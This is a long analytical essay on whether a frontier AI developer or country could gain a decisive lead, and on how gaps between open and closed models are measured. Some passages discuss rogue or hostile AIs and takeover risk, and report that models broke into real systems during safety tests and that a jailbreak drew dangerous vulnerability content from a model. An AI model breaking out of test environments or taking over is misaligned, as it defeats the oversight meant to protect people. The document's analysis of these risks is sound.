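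Ability is harder to establish because several countries now have nuclear weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale proposes that a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. AI might help a state do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, doubt that this would give an attacker enough confidence to strike. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, and a 95% effective strike wouldn't be good enough, since a country with 600 warheads would still have 30. They consider a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their weapons more plausible, but the attacker couldn't test that on the real target either.

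Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, so a leader would not need "godlike" inventions, and that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. He may well be right, but a rival a few months behind would have superintelligence too long before then. In a Forethought conversation about space, Parrack and Davidson discuss a physical advantage that might last longer. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and they ask whether the country could use this to keep rivals out of orbit, and how those rivals might fight back.

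Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to carry out any such plan. A rogue employee could carry out a plan that requires a few hours of control, but one that requires several years gives everyone time to notice.

A rival that expects a short lead to become decisive might attack first. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons, because whoever expects to get it second has to choose between surrender and a desperate attempt to stop the leader. He thinks a lead of only three months could put China in this position. Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI make a similar argument in *AI and International Security* (2026), according to SLDinfo's article of the same name (2026). If AI's benefits are gradual, the country behind loses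 more from a war than from staying behind, but if they are sudden and decisive, it may strike while it still can. That country would have to act on what it expected the lead to become, so a short lead could start a war even if the lead would never have given the leader control.

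## The view that a small group of firms will share the lead

Amodei expects the AI industry to settle at "three, maybe four" large companies, as cloud computing has. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that network effects, where people join because everyone else has, create monopolies like Facebook's, whereas very high entry costs limit an industry to a few large firms. He argued that someone with $100 billion to start an AI company would still have to match the incumbents' skills, and that the added competition would reduce the profits that attracted them.

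Amodei doubts that competition would eliminate the incumbents' profits either. He had in mind a Cournot equilibrium, in which each of a few firms sets its own output while taking the others' as given. In the simplest version, with identical firms and straight-line demand, a monopolist's margin is half the gap between its cost per unit and the most any customer would pay. With three firms the margin is a quarter of the gap, and with four it is a fifth. So a handful of leaders could compete and still have profits to spend on the next model. Amodei has an obvious interest in investors believing this, although Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that the concentration of power in the industry troubles Amodei.

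In June Nathan Lambert made the same comparison in his newsletter, Interconnects, predicting that the leading developers "will be an oligopoly that looks like the cloud market today". He counted only Anthropic and OpenAI among the best at the time, but thought Google might well catch up. In August SemiAnalysis called the two a duopoly. By November Google was first on Arena, so people who agree that the group will be small may still be wrong about who is in it.

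Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts possible AI markets by whether models become interchangeable and whether entry stays expensive. Very large firms dominate whenever entry is expensive. If models are also interchangeable, the firms resemble oil companies selling the same crude. If entry becomes cheap, more companies catch up, or the frontier splits into many niches. On this account, the oligopoly depends mainly on the cost of entry, and the leaders could keep their position even if others could imitate their models.

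### Why followers keep up but rarely pass

Copying costs less than discovery, which keeps followers close to the leaders but can't put them ahead. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) calls perpetual catch-up by open models a "clear, current equilibrium". Lambert explains that leading developers pay enormous sums for training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Followers, often in China, buy these environments later at a steep discount, so they can keep up on established tasks such as coding. By then the leaders are moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where more of the useful data is private. Customers pay extra for a model that can do something new, and the leaders need that revenue to fund the next advance.

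Lambert does not expect the gap to stay fixed, though. In February, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) put the most likely lag at six to nine months, and Lambert was surprised that the leaders' greater resources had not widened it. Two months later, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that American closed developers would clearly draw ahead. Lambert expected them to learn from how millions of people use their coding agents, which followers with fewer users cannot do as well. He also expected Chinese developers of open models to struggle for funding as early as late 2026, with the effects appearing in their models three to nine months later. Much of that period falls in 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

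SemiAnalysis is more impressed by how quickly followers catch up. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5, and Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8. SemiAnalysis calls this halving "remarkably consistent". But the trend has only three data points, and the last depends on counting from Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

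Even a perfect halving would leave the followers behind, because the leaders keep releasing new models. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, so they released about three more while Kimi was catching up with Opus 4.5. Test scores may also make the followers look closer than they are. Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. It puts open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for.

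Ho, writing for Epoch AI, asks how a follower could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Ho judges a method by whether it helps the follower more than the leaders, because one that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap in place.

Ho expects the leaders to make discoveries faster than followers do. Scarcity does encourage followers to find efficient designs, and a small developer can afford to gamble on an odd idea because its training runs cost less. But researchers need a lot of computing power to test ideas, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer, save more computing power the larger the model is. The leaders also pay better. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

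A follower could instead reproduce what the leaders have found. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it with little public information. Its system scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, with roughly half the computing power. But even a follower that learned every secret of a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept working. The leaders can also copy, and open releases make this easy for them.

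The last option is distillation, which Ho thinks helps followers most. Ho guesses that it lets them use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less, and thinks another breakthrough as large as reasoning models might make up the rest.

Passing the leader is harder than these savings suggest. If the leader gains one point a month and copying takes five months, a follower that only copies will stay five points behind. To take the lead, it needs to make discoveries worth more than five points that the leader hasn't already made. The leader can then start copying those discoveries, with ten times as many computers. A follower could still take the lead, and being close helps because it then needs a smaller discovery. Lambert thinks a discovery that cut training costs a hundredfold might be enough, or a way to merge separately trained specialist models. He considers China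 the most likely place for such a discovery because its developers openly build on one another's work.

The leaders can catch up with one another much faster. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is only a rumour, and Anthropic did not release a reasoning model for another five months. But the rumour is plausible, because a company with plenty of computers and experienced staff can test a rival's idea at once. It would also explain how several firms could stay level at the top while everyone else trails them by months.

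### What might change the number of leaders

The leaders' finances are one weak point in this view. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei spends more cautiously than some rivals because even a slight misjudgement could ruin Anthropic. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. If customers settle for models that are good enough, the leaders will have less money for discovery, and fewer of them may survive. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that after a crash the dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways.

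Firms behind the leader also face financial pressure. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that fewer companies will give away competitive models as the cost of building one rises from millions of dollars to billions. Lambert expects the firms that depend on open models to eventually pay for them jointly.

Opinions differ most about what happens if AIs learn to build better AIs. Ho thinks this could widen the gap, but Lambert calls claims that it would give closed developers an unassailable advantage "overblown". Amodei told Patel that the ability to build models could instead spread through the economy until no company had any special protection. He said this would come well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, so only a few companies would have such systems for a long period.

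### Whether leaders in one country would check one another

The optimistic argument requires comparable AIs in more than one country. If the middle view is right and the present leaders keep their lead, the strongest AIs will all belong to companies that are subject to the US government.

The US government has already shown that it can act quickly against the leading firms. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig said the order was the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government also asked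 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes "a fragile truce" after the government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June.

Over security concerns, one government kept a leading developer's best models from the public for about two and a half weeks while restricting another's. It did not take control of the models. But a government that wanted to stop its companies from resisting a takeover, or to use their AIs for one, could pressure them all at once.

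A hypothetical example shows why this matters more than the number of leaders. Suppose each of three American leaders has a 10% chance of failing to act against a rogue AI, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of an event that stops every American leader at once, such as a government order. The chance that nobody acts rises to about 5.1%, and a fourth American leader would reduce it only to about 5%. A foreign rival beyond the government's reach would reduce it to about 2.5%, even if that rival failed half the time. A Chinese follower could therefore add more protection than another American leader, provided it was close enough to the frontier to succeed at least half the time.

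Shared suppliers could also cause several leaders to fail together. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon provide computing power to leading developers, invest in them and sell their models. Anthropic sells Claude through all three companies' clouds, although Alphabet's Google competes with it. Google depends less on others because it designs its own chips and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, controls more AI computing power than anyone else. Nvidia, the main chip supplier to much of the industry, would rather not depend on a few huge customers that might design their own chips. Lambert sees this as Nvidia's financial reason for supporting open models, so at least one powerful supplier gains from more competition among AI developers.

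The developers' safety testing also overlaps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. ComplexDiscovery found that the same outside company had run the test environment in an incident at each developer, though not in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) called this overlap "a single point of failure".

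The companies also face the same temptation to hurry. Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that a company may see the danger and still refuse to slow down because its competitors won't. An agreement to slow down together might solve this, but critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say it could entrench the leaders just as others are trying to catch up.

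The best reply to the worry that the leaders are too alike is that competition gives each company a reason to look for its rivals' faults. The June order followed such a discovery. According to American Companies, researchers at Amazon had documented a way to make Fable 5 produce dangerous material about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow, but before the model returned it added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of tests. Amazon builds its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so even close business ties did not keep the flaw hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models by agreement, and in August 2025 both published their findings, including unflattering ones.

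The evidence that companies make one another more careful is weaker. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models soon after OpenAI did. Meta followed a week later. One company's admission may have made it riskier for the others to stay silent, but a fault at a shared tester could also explain the timing. Similarly, Dubach says in *Two Anthropics* that the leaders' safety policies may resemble one another because regulators put the same pressure on all of them.

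Amazon could find the flaw in Fable 5 because Anthropic had released the model, and it took a government order to get it withdrawn. Rivals have no comparable way to inspect a system that a developer uses only internally, where a hostile AI or an ambitious owner would have the most freedom to prepare.

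## How the distance between developers is measured

DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from two months to eight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months but read DeepSeek's own benchmark results as implying only two. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 2.2 months, the shortest on record for an open-weight model at the time.

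These estimates differ because analysts chose different tests, ran the models in different ways, and used different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Developers rarely publish results on exactly the same benchmarks, so most pairs of models have few scores in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with item response theory, a statistical method that it uses to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. If model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger, and that helps show how hard benchmarks 1 and 3 are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch AI combines many benchmarks this way.

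The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. The method doesn't use release dates, yet the estimated abilities rise in roughly a straight line over time, so it is reasonable to convert points into months as long as the line stays straight.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took these steps:

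1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score among those already released.
2. Look back for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than this one.
3. Count the days since that date.

The second step needs a test of significance because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It drew at random from the real benchmark results, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and then refitted the whole index. Repeating this gave each model many slightly different scores.

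Epoch AI used a paired bootstrap, which compares two models only within the same random draw. A draw that raises one model's score may also raise the other's, so the difference between the scores can be much more certain than either score. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the draws.

This rule produced the average lag of four months. The average gap of 8 points has a 90% interval of 7 to 11. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

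A simple calculation supports the longer figure. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since mid-2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about 6.4 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals about 5.6 to 8.8 months. Scores on the last day of the study give a similar result. GPT-5.5 Pro then led with 159.4, and Kimi K2.6 was the highest-scoring open-weight model. Kimi had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so by the central estimates Kimi was more than six months behind.

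The four-month figure is therefore closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to a best guess. The 5% rule also favors the follower when scores are uncertain. If an open model had taken fewer tests, its score would be less certain, and it would be harder to show that any closed model was better. Its measured lag could then shrink without any change in the models.

Small changes in these averages don't mean much either. In October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023. It described 7 points as similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. But in the scores that accompanied the May study, those two models are less than 3 points apart, because Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as new results come in. Such revisions could easily produce a rise from 7 points to 8.

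Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. The index leaves out any model with too few results on public benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no score in the May data, although it had been out for a month.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

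p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The model's chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher.

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converted ability into points on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

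OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of success on a task are about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro's score was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

These are the results on the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 Pro:

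| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
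| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Nearly all of the distance comes from the first three rows, which cover hacking challenges, rewriting programs in another language, and abstract puzzles. V4 Pro averaged 41% on those three tests, against 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six it averaged 88%, slightly above Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. Those six results alone would have supported DeepSeek's more flattering comparisons.

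DeepSeek also reported mixed results in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It claimed that V4 matched GPT-5.4 in programming competitions, but acknowledged that V4 and other open models still trailed closed ones at agentic coding, which is closer to what CAISI's harder tests measure.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to all three tests that drive CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and used its statistical model to estimate the full score. PortBench is private to CAISI. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory, has put the gap at three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1.

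Others distrust the evaluator. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and notes that the gap looks steady on the Artificial Analysis index but grows on CAISI's chart. It is unclear which result the US government would prefer, because a wide gap suggests that its limits on chip sales to China are working, while a narrow one is an argument for tighter limits.

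CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The commitment meant that CAISI could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. But a set of tests can favour one side from the start, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to see whether it does.

Secrecy also makes PortBench useful, because DeepSeek could not have trained on its questions. ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a private foundation, showed a gap of about the same size. V4 Pro was therefore probably further behind than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. The eight-month figure is less certain, because it depends heavily on three tests and on weighting the domains equally.

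The disagreement recurred with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

### Why percentage gaps say little

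News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which doesn't correspond to any length of time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. On Arena, which scores models by user votes, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, so the lead was 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

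Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter. A lead of 39 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Leaving ties aside, users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score adds nothing, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the American lead would fall to 1.6%; subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

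A win rate of 56% is still a narrow lead, but many questions people ask chatbots are easy. When both models answer well, the vote is close to a coin toss, even if one model would be much better at a week of programming. A rough conversion suggests that the Arena gap is compatible with a lag of several months. *Frontier Lag*, which audits the AI models used in academic papers, treats 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equivalent to about 95 on Arena. If smaller gaps convert in proportion, 39 Arena points are about 5 index points, or four months of progress. The conversion comes from matching positions within one collection of papers, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

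The Arena scores themselves are also in doubt. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues which found that developers can test several versions of a model privately, and that training on more Arena data improves results on tests derived from Arena. Some of a model's standing may therefore come from learning what Arena's voters like.

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate has a different problem, which is that the percentage depends on how the scores are compared. According to Mint, Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score. But DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so by that measure DeepSeek's did about 14% worse.

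CAISI's formula shows how much such gaps depend on the difficulty of the questions. If two models' abilities differ by one unit, the stronger model gets 73% on questions that the weaker one gets right half the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. On questions so easy that the weaker model gets 98.2%, the stronger one gets 99.3%, a gap of about one point, even though the difference in ability is the same.

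So a fall from 15% to 3% could mean that Chinese models had caught up, or that both countries' models had few questions left to get wrong. Both may well be partly true. To convert the 3% into a lag in time, Lea would need to know when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same questions. One good release can also change the figure a lot, since only three of the 15 ranked models are Chinese.

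### Public tests, private tests and how they go wrong

The comparison of 17 benchmarks that found longer lags on private tests used a simpler method than item response theory. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They noted when a closed model first crossed each one and how many months later an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

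The comparison used about 110 crossings from nine public and eight private benchmarks. If the private results are right, public benchmarks miss almost half the gap between open and closed models.

The most likely reason is contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. A developer can also train on tasks that are similar, but not identical, to those in a public test. This may teach a real skill, but a narrower one than the score implies.

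Lambert suspects that Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. But Lambert calls it naive to think that this explains their success, since their models are also strong in use. Lambert also estimates that the focus of benchmarking changes every 12 to 18 months, and cites Google's Gemini 3 as a model with superb scores that few people used for agents. Gemini 3 is a closed American model, so the gap between scores and usefulness is not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

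Private tests are not fully private either. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and evaluators send the questions in ARC-AGI's semi-private sets to closed models through the developers' own servers. Both could help closed models and so make the gap look larger than it is. The analysts also had to leave out thresholds when an important model had no score on the test, and they relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which ones to drop. The difference between public and private tests is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

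A test stops being useful for comparisons once the best models get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. The mathematics tests in CAISI's July evaluation were saturated. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But on PortBench, Mythos scored 80% and GLM-5.2 only 42%. A suite full of saturated tests will give leaders and followers similar scores, however far apart they are on harder work.

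Bad questions make this worse, because a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Stanford HAI reports invalid question rates of 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. But its chart labels the figures as precision among 50 questions, so they probably describe the questions that looked most suspicious, not whole tests.

The evaluator also has to decide how much work a model may do, because an AI agent that can write more text, run more commands and check its answers more often will usually solve more tasks. CAISI limited every model to one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and to 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. More expensive tokens counted for more toward the limit. CAISI also gave every model the same basic software for running commands.

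Brand and Lambert argue that such simple set-ups understate what models can do. Companies train models to work in particular coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a test without those tools may miss much of their ability. They mention that Bun, a widely used programming tool, has moved to a different programming language through changes to a million lines of code, a job that would still seem impossible judging by benchmarks. Better tools would raise both sides' scores, though, and it's unclear which side would gain more. Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap, and Brand thinks open models are closer.

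Even the wording of the prompt can change a model's score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than most of the differences between leading models on the same tests.

Measurements of open-weight models have one more source of error because anyone can host the models. A hosting company may make a model slightly worse by introducing a bug or by compressing the model to save money. This particularly affects private tests, because their owners often avoid sending secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers and use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. A private test can therefore lengthen the measured lag in two ways, by removing the advantage of contamination and by adding a disadvantage from bad hosting.

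CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but this appears to be the version Z.ai offers customers, and CAISI checked that it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI still found lags of six and eight months, so faulty hosting is unlikely to be the main reason private tests show a larger gap.

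CAISI's July evaluation tested versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, but they are the right ones for judging whether one developer's AI could restrain another's, because a developer can switch off its own safeguards.

### What a better measure would need

A better measure would start by naming the ability it measures. CAISI itself says that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A single figure for the lag averages over skills that spread at different speeds. GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model in cyber tasks. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind.

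The test would need enough questions to measure each of these abilities. CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. Some questions should be too hard for today's leaders, so that scores can still rise as followers improve.

Evaluators can also get more information from each question. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts Epoch AI's index by measuring how far a model's program beats or falls short of a human expert's. Two models that both fail a task can receive different scores if one came close. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in the results. This would help evaluators tell a real difference in ability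 from an unlucky choice of questions.

To measure a lag in months, the evaluator has to give old and new models the same test. If the questions change every year, an apparent change in the lag may come from the new questions. Ideally, the evaluator would keep a fixed set of hidden questions and test each new leading model on them as it appears, with the same budget and the best tools available for that model. The evaluator would then publish the lag and the level gap, each with a margin of error, and the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

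When a test's questions are kept secret, readers have to trust whoever keeps them. An American and a Chinese institute could each write a private test and run both countries' released models on it. If both institutes found a similar lag, it would be hard to blame the result on one government's agenda. The measured lag would still cover only the models that developers had chosen to release.

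## How often the lead changes hands among American developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led the index from then until June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

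The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, and reads it as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. But a company that overtakes its own best model still has the lead. Sorted by company, Epoch AI's table contains ten changes of hands and seven cases of OpenAI replacing itself. (Where a company released several versions on one day, only the highest-scoring one counts.)

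| Company | Leading models | Took the lead | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
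| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 February 2026 | 145 by 30 June |

The seven-week figure applies to models rather than companies. After GPT-4 lost first place, OpenAI still led for 683 of the next 852 days, or about 80%. Anthropic led for 124 days and Google for 45. This suggests that OpenAI usually led, with the other two close enough to overtake it at times.

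### How firm the record is

Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the previous top score by any amount. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day with 155.6 and 155.9 points, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without that pair, the lead changed companies only eight times. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

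Epoch AI's re-estimates of the index can also change which company led in the past. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Fable 5 has 161.0, so on those scores OpenAI never lost the lead. On the scores that Epoch AI published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led for two weeks from 19 February, but by July its score had dropped below those of both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. A later Epoch AI page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gives OpenAI's best model of December 2025 one point more than Opus 4.6, which would mean that Anthropic did not take the lead in February either.

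These revisions affect OpenAI's long spells in the lead much less than its rivals' short ones. The exact number of lead changes is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

### From June to November 2026

OpenAI's position has weakened since June. GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, raised the top score on Epoch AI's scale to 167. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra only level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index, though Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

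Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, and at first restricted who could use it. Restricted models may be missing from Epoch AI's scores, which cover only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Google has been releasing models more often, and by 20 November it had released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis called a small gain.

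Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* cites Anthropic's own tests on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, in which Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. A developer's own comparison deserves some suspicion, but Fable 5.2's lead is consistent with its first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Each of the three companies was first or tied for first on some ranking in late November, so they look closer to equal than they did for most of the previous two years.

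Individual models drop quickly in the rankings. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* shows that the model ranked first when it came out in November 2025 but 55th of 240 once the top score had reached 173.

### Counting near-peers

Changes at the top show only who came first. It also matters how many companies were close behind, and one can count them by choosing a cut-off in points and asking how many other developers have a released model within that distance of the leader's best. These were the top models of seven developers in Epoch AI's May 2026 table:

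| Developer | Best model | Score | Interval | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 156–167 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154–165 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 153–164 | 3.2 |
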